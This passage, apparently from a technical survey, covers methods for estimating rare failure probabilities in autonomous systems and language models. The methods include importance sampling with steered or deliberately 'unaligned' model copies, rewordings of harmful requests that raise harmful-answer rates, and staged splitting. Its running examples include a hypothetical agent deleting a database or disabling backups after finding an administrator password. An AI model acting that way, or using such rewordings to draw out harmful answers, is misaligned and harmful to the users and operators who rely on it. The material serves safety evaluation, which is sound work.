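Step 3 chooses the proposal in the family that is closest to the ideal one, as measured by KL divergence. The temporary thresholds matter because the first batch usually contains no real failures to learn from. Staged methods also use intermediate thresholds, but in a different way.

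The 20-step agent has no score for near misses, so the tester would need actual failures at the start. With enough failures and a family that uses the same deletion probability at every step, the method sets that probability to 0.05, because a typical failure has one deletion in 20 steps. A family that allows a different probability for each step could do worse. Suppose the first 2,000 rollouts contain four failures, with one deletion each. The fitted proposal would then give deletion zero probability at 16 or more of the 20 steps. This would violate the condition for an unbiased estimate, and the estimate would on average be at most about a fifth of μ.

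A family that is too simple also causes errors. In one of Owen's examples, a failure occurs when either of two random quantities exceeds 6. With a single normal distribution, the method moved towards one of the two failure regions, missed the other, and gave an estimate of about half the true value. Arief and colleagues found the same in a test with two failure regions, where the estimates were consistently about 50% too low even though the reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. A proposal made of two normal distributions performed well, but choosing it required knowing there were two regions.

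Their own method calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure rather than an exact estimate. It trains a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of everything inside. In a simulation of a car following another, the method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to assess a crash rate of around 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for direct sampling. The upper limit is guaranteed only if any disturbance more extreme than a dangerous one is also dangerous. That is plausible for hard braking, but an agent's actions have no natural order from less to more extreme.

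### Crashes on a simulated highway

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) ran an early large-scale test on self-driving software in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with six vehicles, one of them under test. They based the ordinary behaviour of the other five on public traffic recordings. The cross-entropy method could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 numbers that governed how the other drivers behaved. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision.

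The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. Under these proposals, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. To keep the weights stable, O'Kelly and colleagues tightly limited how far the drivers' behaviour could move from normal, which also limited how common they could make the dangerous events.

For one driving program, 100,000 importance-sampling runs estimated the probability of the rarest event at 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. The same number of direct runs gave the same estimate, with a standard error of 14. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs. Direct sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 6, so importance sampling was less precise for the same total number of runs.

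Importance sampling looked more efficient for a second program, which drove using camera images. Learning the proposal took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 further runs gave an estimate of 59 in a million, with a standard error of 18. Direct sampling gave 113 in a million, with a standard error of 46. Importance sampling gave the lower estimate at all four danger thresholds reported for this program, by 33% to 56%. This may be chance, because the four comparisons are not independent and the direct estimates are noisy, but a proposal that missed some kinds of crash would also produce lower estimates.

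### Proposals that respond to the situation

The ideal proposal for the 20-step agent changes as the task goes on. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network to make this kind of adjustment. At each step, the network takes the current state as input, such as an aircraft's height and speed, and outputs the distribution for the next disturbance. The algorithm keeps a set of trajectories, replaces them with new ones that better represent likely failures, and trains the network to reproduce the set. It counts near misses as partial failures throughout training because real failures are too rare to learn from alone.

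They tested it on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The last three columns give the average size of the error, relative to the true failure probability:

| System | Steps | Failures per million runs | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 20 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 59 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
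| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 22 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 66 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side, but the cross-entropy method sampled falls to only one. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake. The state-dependent proposal sampled falls to both sides, and its error was 6%. That is about as small an error as the experiment could measure, because the reference value came from ten million direct runs with about 200 failures and is uncertain by about 7%.

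Other recent methods use normalizing flows, neural networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one and can still calculate exact probabilities. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) ran the cross-entropy method in the space of the simple distribution. For a racing car, this improved the estimated failure probability from 96% too low to 4% too low. For a 12-dimensional model of an F-16, the estimate was still 61% too low, and it was nearly identical in all 20 trials. That estimate used 400,000 samples. With as many samples and a failure probability of 0.43%, direct sampling would have had a relative error of about 2%.

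*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows and describes the trade-off common to all these methods. A proposal that is too narrow misses part of the failure region, and one that is too wide wastes samples outside it.

In the vehicle tests, the proposal controlled a few continuous disturbances at each step, and a score such as the distance to a collision could guide it. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. A table of adjusted probabilities for every possible history would be too large to build, so proposals for language models are usually altered versions of the models.

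## Biased copies of language models as samplers

An altered copy of an agent's own model is a convenient proposal distribution because it produces fluent text, responds to earlier events, and gives an exact probability for every token it generates. The tester samples text from the copy and runs the original model on the same text to get the two probabilities needed for the importance weight.

Making a copy fail more often is easy, but the copy is useful only if it fails in the same ways as the original, and in roughly the same proportions. Angell and colleagues build such a copy by adjusting the model's internal activations while it writes, and Yang and colleagues do so by retraining the model's weights.

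### Steering, mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues first find a direction in the model's activations that is associated with the behaviour they want to measure. They then shift the activations along this direction, which is known as steering, to make the behaviour more common. A single number sets the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces more failures, but also more text that the original model would rarely produce, which makes the weights uneven. Two further settings keep the copy close to the original.

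The first is mixing. At every position, the copy's probability for a token becomes

q(token) = (1 − α) × q_steered(token) + α × p(token),

where p is the original's probability and α is between 0 and 1. No token can then contribute a factor above 1/α to the weight. This gives weaker protection than Hesterberg's defensive mixture, which limits the weight of the whole trajectory to 1/λ. Mixing token by token limits it only to (1/α)ⁿ for n tokens. With an α of 0.5 and 20 tokens, that is about a million.

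The second setting is the point at which the original model takes over from the steered copy. The steered copy writes only the first few tokens, so only those tokens affect the weight. Switching works well for chat answers, because their opening words often determine whether the model will comply. It is riskier for long tasks. The earlier proposal that made the 20-step agent delete the database half the time at the first step in effect switched back to the original after one step, and it usually missed 95% of the danger.

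Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method to choose the strength, α and the switching point, using harmful answers written by copies with random settings. They can compare settings without generating new answers, because a copy can compute the probability of a stored answer in one pass. They chose the settings using a tenth of their test requests and used the resulting copy for all of them. This reduces computation, but the copy may fit poorly where a request leads to unusual failures.

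### How well the estimates match direct sampling

The main test used the 313 harmful requests and five small models from the repeated-sampling experiment described earlier. For most requests, 1,000 answers from the steered copy gave about the same probability estimate as 10,000 from the original. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴. At that rate, a tester who drew 500 direct samples would see no failures 95% of the time.

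They also tested two models on harmless but leading questions to measure how often the models flattered the user or made things up. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than making things up.

The comparison can confirm little about estimates below 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no failures, so a request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ would be included only about 10% of the time, and direct sampling would then overestimate its probability by at least a factor of ten. Some of the reported estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², and the experiment doesn't check them.

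The method did less well in an outside test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran it on Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for their own method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They averaged five estimates of 1,024 samples each. The last column below gives the standard error that direct sampling would have had with the same number of samples.

| Type of harmful request | Rate in 10,000 direct samples | Steered-copy estimate | Error | Standard error of direct sampling |
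|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 28% |

In the first two rows, the steered copy produced harmful answers less often than the original. The rerun therefore probably had poor settings, and its results are better evidence of how much the method depends on tuning than of what it can achieve. These failures are also common enough to measure directly.

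The poor result in Liu and colleagues' other test is harder to dismiss. A very small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 81,000 attempts, while 45% of the steered copy's samples were toxic. Yet the estimates varied so much over 40 repetitions that the method was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling. They varied because the toxic stories had very uneven weights.

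Samples from a steered copy are also hard to reuse. A developer that broadens its definition of harm can normally judge old rollouts again to get a valid new estimate. Liu and colleagues tried this with samples from a steered copy tuned to a strict definition of toxicity. The estimate was 3% off under that definition but 58% too low under the broadest one, because the copy had rarely written the milder stories that the broadest definition counted as toxic.

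Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either, and it can make a single mistake more damaging. A refusal is usually more probable under the original model than under the biased copy, so its weight is usually above 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by more than 0.001, which is more than ten times the true value if μ is 10⁻⁴.

### The same request in different words

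Reducing the computation needed for each estimate made it practical to measure how much a model's failure probability depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get around the tested models' safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

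The worst of 25 noisy estimates will tend to be too high, so they checked by direct sampling. They drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, in the original wording and in the rewording with the highest estimate:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Requests with a harmful answer, worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

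An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be far from the failure probability in real use. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 wordings of the Llama request above, the average failure probability would be at least 1.1%, about 80,000 times that of the original wording. A tester with a limited budget would learn more from rough estimates for many wordings than from a precise estimate for one.

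Angell and colleagues also used the rewordings to forecast the worst case. If F(c) is the share of wordings with a failure probability of at most c, the chance that at least one of n new wordings has a failure probability above c is 1 − F(c)ⁿ. Estimates of F from 30% of the rewordings predicted the results for the other 70% well. But the split was random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. The result doesn't show that the forecast would work for new kinds of request.

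### Training a copy to fail

The cross-entropy step needs examples of failure to learn from, but a tester has none when the probability of failure is 10⁻⁸. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their method, Iterative Unalignment, by training the copy on a signal separate from the failure they want to measure.

Failure is defined by a yes-or-no question about the finished trajectory, such as whether the agent deleted important data. If the answer is "no" for every run in a batch, the answers don't show how to make failure more likely. The training signal, called a surrogate, therefore has to vary even among runs that don't fail. For example, if the failure is the appearance of a certain word, the surrogate can be the word's log probability, averaged over all positions. Training can raise this average before the copy has ever produced the word.

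The surrogate can be broader than the failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that first gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command. A tester could reward the copy for the command alone. Some of the copy's runs would then lack the permissions. Those runs would waste some computing, but the final count would exclude them. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse, because the copy may almost never produce the failures that the surrogate leaves out.

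Training starts from the original model and proceeds in rounds:

1. The current copy writes a batch of 128 outputs.
2. The software computes the average of S(τ) − λ × R(τ) over the batch, where S is the surrogate, R is a penalty for drifting from the original and λ is the strength of the penalty. It adjusts the copy's weights slightly to raise this average.
3. It computes the importance weights of the batch and uses them to update λ.
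4. After 300 rounds, the tester freezes the copy, draws fresh outputs and computes the usual importance-sampling estimate. Only the real definition of failure counts at this stage.

The penalty adds up, over every position in the output, the KL divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the original's:

R(τ) = the sum over positions of [the sum over all tokens u of q(u) × ln(q(u) / p(u))].

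The KL penalty discourages the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail. It depends mainly on what the copy writes often, so a batch gives a usable measurement of it. The variance of the final estimate depends instead on the spread of the weights among failures, which a sample from the copy can badly underestimate.

No fixed λ works throughout. If it is too small, the copy collapses onto a handful of failures and the estimates come out far too low. If it is too large, the copy hardly ever fails. The software therefore updates it after each round:

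new λ = λ × exp(η × (target − observed)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment and "observed" is the effective sample size as a share of the number of outputs. λ also has a minimum value. The target is 0.5% of the batch until a tenth of the outputs are failures. After that, the software looks only at the failures and aims for 10%. Given the blind spots of effective sample size, Yang and colleagues use it only to tune the penalty.

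### Gains and losses on 319 events

The experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. In 246 of the 319 events tested, a particular token appears in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. In another 63, a simple classifier rates the output as profane. The other ten require three particular words, in a set order or in any order.

The accuracy standard required 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. To meet it, direct sampling needs about 3/μ outputs for an event of probability μ, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, direct sampling needed about 92 million outputs and Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100. On one graphics processor, Iterative Unalignment took about 37 minutes including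 training, compared with 25 days for direct sampling. In this probability range, it reduced computing time by an average factor of more than 800 at every output length and level of accuracy shown for GPT-2.

Small samples gave rough but usable estimates. With 128 outputs from the trained copy, the error for GPT-2 events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, meaning that 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For a one-in-100-million event, a developer could use such an estimate to rule out a probability of one in a million. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 to reach the same accuracy on 10-token outputs.

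The savings were much smaller for events that required three words, and for common events the method cost more than it saved. These are six of the ten, all on GPT-2:

| Event | Probability | Outputs, direct sampling | Outputs, trained copy | Speed relative to direct sampling, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| Three words in order | 0.00010 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
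| Three words in order | 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |
| Three words in any order | 0.000081 | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 times |
| Three words in any order | 0.0000037 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

Using a trained copy can be slower than direct sampling because training takes about as long as generating 46,000 ordinary outputs from GPT-2. Direct sampling needs about 3/μ outputs, where μ is the event's probability, so training saves time only if the event is rarer than about one in 15,000. The rarest profanity event in 10-token outputs from GPT-2, at about one in 12,000, was not quite rare enough. The trained copy needed 64 outputs, compared with 34,858 for direct sampling, but by the paper's timings the job would have taken about 213 seconds including training, compared with 160 for direct sampling.

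Each copy also serves only one event and one prompt, so the work of making it must be repeated for every new combination. Checking an agent that can fail in 50 ways would require either 50 copies or a surrogate broad enough to cover all the failures.

Retraining the weights improved the estimates. Yang and colleagues also trained simpler copies that only added a fixed shift to the model's activations or final scores, and these lost more of their advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened. Copies that learned the same kinds of shifts with a gradient-free cross-entropy search showed no measurable advantage over direct sampling on rare events in 50-token outputs.

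### Why the test events were words

Yang and colleagues chose events with no obvious connection to safety, such as whether a model writes a particular word in a story, because they could find the true probabilities of these events. Finding the true probability of a rare harm that only a judge can recognise is almost impossible.

For each ordinary output, they add up the original model's probability of writing the target token at each position until the token first appears:

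estimate from one output = p(target | h₁) + p(target | h₂) + …

The average over many outputs equals μ in expectation, and every output contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears in it. The same outputs can be used to estimate μ for every token in the vocabulary. With about a million outputs from GPT-2, the standard error for an event with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ was 0.74% of that probability. Counting appearances would have taken over 4 trillion outputs to reach the same standard error.

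The same calculation works on the 20-step agent. Its chance of deleting the database is 0.0001 at every step, so a single safe rollout gives an estimate of 20 × 0.0001 = 0.0020, almost exactly μ. When a failure consists of one recognisable token, a tester who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need a biased copy. Importance sampling is for failures that can take many forms, whose true rates are also the hardest to check.

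The experiments show that a trained copy can recover very small probabilities when the surrogate closely matches the event. They don't test harms that take judgment to identify, tools, or outputs longer than 50 tokens. One small experiment tested a copy on events it was not trained for, created by adding required words or acceptable alternatives. The error grew as the surrogate matched the event less closely. For a failure such as "the agent misled its user", the surrogate would probably match poorly from the start.

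### Insecure code and missed failures

The test closest to a realistic failure involves insecure code. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to write more secure code. They built biased copies by reversing the change that training had made to the model's token probabilities. For one of their estimators, they chose among these copies with Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy procedure and reweighted 1,024 outputs.

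The reweighted estimates were good when the insecure code took a single form. On 29 cases where the model completed one short expression, the typical error was a factor of 1.19. Another 12 cases required the model to write the body of a function, which can go wrong in several ways. After the fact, Reichherzer and colleagues checked how many of the failures found by direct sampling also appeared among the biased outputs:

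| Share of the original's failures also found in biased outputs | Failure rate by direct sampling | Estimate divided by that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 0.00010 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 0.0011 | 1.58 |
| 82% to 100% (eight cases) | 0.00009 to 0.029 | 0.70 to 1.55 |

In the first row the estimate is about 60 times too low, and its 95% interval runs only from 0.010 to 0.026 times the direct rate. The copy failed in a different way from the original, and a tester could not have detected the missed failures from the copy's outputs. The left-hand column would have revealed the problem, but a tester can fill it in only by finding the original's failures through direct sampling, which the method is meant to avoid. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore treat reweighting as a cross-check on a different estimate, which they extrapolate from the rate at which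 the copies fail.

### From one answer to a whole task

Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't write out reasoning first, but they propose extending the method to longer interactions. The formula is the one given earlier for an agent's steps, with everything the model writes in a turn taking the place of an action:

μ = the average of w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ × J(τ) over runs of the copy, where wₜ is the importance weight of turn t.

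Something has to reply to the copy between turns. The probabilities of these replies cancel from the weights, as the environment's did earlier, but each reply must still be as likely as it would be in real use. Real users can't talk to a deliberately unsafe model, so Angell and colleagues suggest a simulated user. An agent would also need isolated or simulated tools, since a copy built to cause damage shouldn't have access to live systems. The result is then the failure probability in the simulated world. The simulation has to be most accurate in conversations that are going wrong, which are rare in the records a developer would use to build it.

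For models that reason before answering, the weights have to account for the reasoning, even if the judge reads only the answer. This makes trajectories much longer and the weights more uneven.

One possible remedy is to use the biased copy at only one step, chosen at random for each run, and the original model at every other step. Suppose the copy deletes the 20-step agent's database half the time at that step. If the tester averages each run's probability under the proposal over the 20 steps where the copy could have been used, nearly all failures have the same weight, about 0.004, and estimating the failure probability with a 10% error takes about 100 runs. A 200-step version of the task also takes about 100 runs, compared with 266,000 when the deletion probability was 0.05 at every step. But this works only because one bad choice is enough to cause the failure. If a failure requires three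 unlikely choices at different steps, using the copy for one of them leaves the other two as unlikely as before.

Steering and retraining require access to the model's weights. Reichherzer and colleagues' approach needs only the full next-token probabilities of two versions of a model, but companies with closed models don't usually give outsiders those either. The Markov chain method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) needs only the model's completions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in their tests in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), but they estimate how often prompts from an artificial distribution cause a severe behaviour, not how often an agent fails at a given task.

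Only the developer of a closed agent could use a biased copy of it. No published test of a biased copy appears to involve tools or more than one turn. The longest outputs with verified probabilities below one in a million are Yang and colleagues' 50-token stories.

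## Reaching rare failures in stages

Staged methods leave the agent unchanged and break a rare failure into a series of steps, each common enough to observe. The tester keeps the runs that came closest to failing, generates variations on them, and looks for any that come closer still. This approach suits failures that require several unlikely choices in a row, where biasing a single step achieves little.

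### Multiplying conditional probabilities

The tester needs a closeness score, a number s(τ) that rises as a trajectory gets nearer to failure and reaches a final level when it fails. Two well-known staged methods, multilevel splitting and subset simulation, follow nearly the same procedure:

1. Run the agent N times and score every run.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the runs pass, such as the top 10%. Discard the rest.
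3. Copy the survivors and vary the copies until there are N runs again, all of them past the threshold.
4. Set a higher threshold in the same way, and repeat until enough runs reach the level that counts as failure.
5. Multiply the shares that passed at each stage.

If the thresholds are L₁, L₂ and so on up to the failure level Lₘ, the calculation is

μ = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₘ | s ≥ Lₘ₋₁).

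Each factor after the first is the conditional probability that a run passes a threshold, given that it has passed the previous one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this approach as replacing one extremely rare event with a sequence of more frequent ones. Both methods are types of sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of samples through a series of distributions.

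If the runs are independent and pₖ is the share that pass stage k, the error is roughly

(relative error)² ≈ the sum of (1 − pₖ) / (N × pₖ) over all stages.

With six stages of 1,000 runs each and 10% passing each stage, the estimate of μ is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each stage adds 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009 to the squared relative error, for a total of 0.054, so the relative error is about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to match that error, compared with 6,000 for the staged method. The advantage grows as failures get rarer, because a failure ten times rarer takes only one more stage. For a one-in-a-billion failure, nine stages (9,000 runs) give a relative error of about 28%, and direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match it.

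### Related runs

The variations in step 3 are rarely independent, because each resembles the run it came from. If 1,000 related runs are only as informative as 250 independent ones, the error in the six-stage example rises from 23% to 46%.

The runs also become more closely related with each stage. In the example, 100 runs pass the first threshold and each becomes ten. Even if luck alone decides which runs survive after that, only about 29 of the 100 will have any descendants among the final failures. If the variations keep the beginning of the original run, every failure found will have one of those 29 or so beginnings, and the test may have lost a kind of failure that starts differently.

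### Scores that mislead

Suppose an agent must complete three steps to cause a disaster. In one run in 100, it finds an administrator's password. In one in 100 of those runs, it uses the password to switch off the backups, and in one in 100 of those, it deletes the database. The probability of failure is therefore one in a million. If the score is the number of steps completed, three stages of 10,000 runs each can estimate this probability with an error of about 17%. Direct sampling would need about 34 million runs to achieve the same error.

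Now suppose that in another nine runs per million, the same agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes it without looking for a password. The true failure probability is then ten in a million. In 91% of tests, no such run appears among the first 10,000, and the later stages start only from runs that found the password. The estimate in those tests is therefore about one in a million, a tenth of the true value, and repeated tests will usually give similar estimates. If such a run does appear, the estimate is about ten times too high.

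Some failures happen without warning. The 20-step agent's safe runs are all equally far from deleting its database, so there is no way to rank them, and staging has no advantage over direct sampling.

The ideal score for a half-finished run is the probability that it will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating this score means adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation that fails, and that before the first token the score equals μ, the number the tester is trying to find. Training a model to predict the score from past runs doesn't avoid the problem, because only about one in every 1/μ ordinary runs fails.

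### Copying half-finished responses

Liu and colleagues apply splitting to text while the model is writing it. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, gives every partial response a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At set checkpoints, it groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to failure and allots about the same number of partial responses to each group.

Suppose there are 1,000 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.001. At a checkpoint, 990 look harmless and ten look dangerous, and the method allots 500 places to each group. The harmless group is cut to 500 responses with a weight of 0.00198 each. The ten dangerous responses are copied to make 500, with a weight of 0.00002 each. The model then continues all 1,000. A failure that grows out of the dangerous group adds only 0.00002 to the estimate, but the sample is far more likely to contain one.

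Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever score the tester uses for sorting, though a poor score makes it more variable. They compute their score from the model's internal activations, which can indicate early whether the finished response will be safe. All the text comes from the original model, so the samples remain useful if a developer changes its definition of harm, unlike samples from steered copies.

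Yang and colleagues had less success with a related method. At each point in a response, it generated 20 two-token continuations and averaged the log probability of the target word across them to decide which partial responses to copy. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling, because the population had filled with copies of a few high-scoring openings. Weighted Ensemble reduces this problem to some extent by keeping at least one place in the population for every group.

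To copy a half-finished agent run, the tester must also copy its environment, including the files it has changed and the programs it has started. The tester can do this if the environment is a virtual machine, but can't copy an outside website partway through a transaction.

### RARETRAP and runaway responses

In RARETRAP, a method from Eshra and colleagues, the variations are in the prompt. Small changes to a prompt are hard to define because words are discrete, so RARETRAP makes its changes to a list of numbers that determines the prompt:

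1. Draw 200 numbers at random from a normal distribution. This list is called the latent variable.
2. Convert it, by a fixed rule, into 40 points in the space where a small helper model represents tokens. Replace each point with the nearest token to get a prompt.
3. Send the prompt to the model under test and score the response for severity.
4. After 1,000 prompts, set the threshold at the top 10% and keep those 100.
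5. Nudge the numbers behind each surviving prompt nine times in succession. If a nudged prompt gets a response that still passes the threshold, keep it. Otherwise, count the previous prompt again. This makes 1,000 prompts for 900 new queries.
6. Repeat until at least 10% of the responses reach the final threshold, then multiply the shares.

If 20 of the first 200 responses already reach the final threshold, the software stops and reports their share directly.

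Eshra and colleagues measured two kinds of response that waste computing resources, those of at least 20,000 tokens and those that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both have natural scores, such as length for the first. For the model Nemotron-Nano-9B, the length thresholds were 637, 1,267 and 20,000 tokens. In the last stage, 93% of responses with at least 1,267 tokens reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a response that long was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093.

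The tests covered ten open-weight models and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are some of the estimated probabilities of a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

| Model | Prompts from the helper Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from a different helper |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.385 | 0.995 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.305 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.0093 | 0.545 |
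| Qwen3-14B | 0.0039 | 0.0033 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.0013 | 0.0067 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 0.013 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.00034 | not tested |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. Estimating the figure for Claude took 3,700 queries. If those queries had been independent, the estimate's error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would have needed about 100,000 queries to achieve the same error.

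These probabilities don't describe real use, because the prompts are strings of tokens that happen to lie near random points, and few users write anything like them. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts sent to Claude. Changing the helper model changes the mix of prompts, which raised the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B almost sixtyfold. With the same helper, lengthening the prompts from 20 to 80 tokens cut the estimate for Qwen3-14B from 0.010 to 0.00086. Eshra and colleagues call their results controlled reference measures, suitable for comparing models on the same prompts.

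The open-weight models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompt. The frontier models used their default random decoding, so their figures also reflect randomness from decoding.

Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times for each of four combinations of model and behaviour and compared the results with direct sampling. In all four cases, the average estimate was inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities that these checks covered, and the method remains untested on much rarer events.

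Tied scores are a known weakness. When many responses have the same length, as can happen, the share that passes a threshold may not be the 10% that the formula assumes. In one test on Qwen3-14B, the threshold was 275 tokens at two stages in a row. The test ran for six stages and 5,500 queries, and the results table gives no estimate for it.

### A Markov chain of rewritten endings

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* replaces thresholds with a gradual bias. It aims to sample each text τ with a probability proportional to

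P(τ) × exp(λ × s(τ)),

where λ sets how strongly the bias favours high scores. At a λ of 0, this is the original model. The method gets such samples from a Markov chain, a sequence of texts in which each is a revision of the last:

1. Choose a random point in the current text and delete everything after it.
2. Have the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new text if its score is at least as high. If the score has fallen by d, keep it with probability exp(−λd), and otherwise go back to the old text.

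The model generates the new endings itself, so their probabilities cancel and the tester needs only the text. The chain runs at ten values of λ, and each run starts where the previous one finished. Importance weights then remove the bias and combine the results.

The test used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories. The model wrote 100 tokens at a time from an opening about a rhinoceros in a forest. One score was a readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires, and the other was the log probability of the text. For each score, the chains and direct sampling each generated about 400 million tokens.

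Direct sampling produced few or no samples far from typical values. The chains produced estimates there with much narrower confidence intervals, including for outcomes orders of magnitude less likely than any direct sampling could detect. However, there was no independent check on the estimates at those extremes. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full value, and the paper concludes that these are probably of the right order of magnitude.

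Strongly biased chains also tended to get stuck. The hardest texts to read were nonsense, such as one about a rhinoceros called "Trurururu" whose name went on for dozens of syllables, and almost any new ending scored lower. The beginning of a text also rarely changes. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a random cut falls within the first ten only 1% of the time, and the model must then rewrite nearly everything, which usually lowers a high score. This would be a problem for agents whose failures depend on an early choice.

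### Why the chain found no rare words

Yang and colleagues tried the chain method on events whose true probabilities they knew. Each event was GPT-2 Small writing a particular token somewhere in a 10-token output, and the score was the token's average log probability. They compared the chain with a copy of the model trained by Iterative Unalignment and gave the chain 1.38 times as much computing time.

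| True probability | Chain samples containing the token | Chain estimate | Trained copy's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0067% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chain never produced any of the three tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁵. It raised the frequency of even the most common token by a factor of only 1.7.

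The two tests differ mainly in how the score relates to the event. In the TinyStories test, the score was the quantity being measured, and each long word made a text slightly harder to read, so the chain could advance in small steps. In the other test, the token either appears or does not, and the score only reflects how well the surrounding text suits it, which gave the chain a weak signal. Suppose a text makes the token 100,000 times more likely than usual at one of ten positions and no more likely at the other nine. The token's average log probability rises by about 1.15, so even the strongest bias in the test, a λ of 1, makes such a text only about three times as common.

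Yang and colleagues also evaluated fewer and shorter outputs. They used 128,000 per event, with 1,219 steps per chain at each λ, while the TinyStories test used about eight million, with 40,000 steps. Yang and colleagues kept the same values of λ for every event, whereas *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* advises that the best values probably have to be found case by case. That paper also recommends against using a yes-or-no event as the score, and suggests a graded substitute for safety tests, such as a count of suspicious words. Longer chains or a better score might therefore have found some of the missing tokens.

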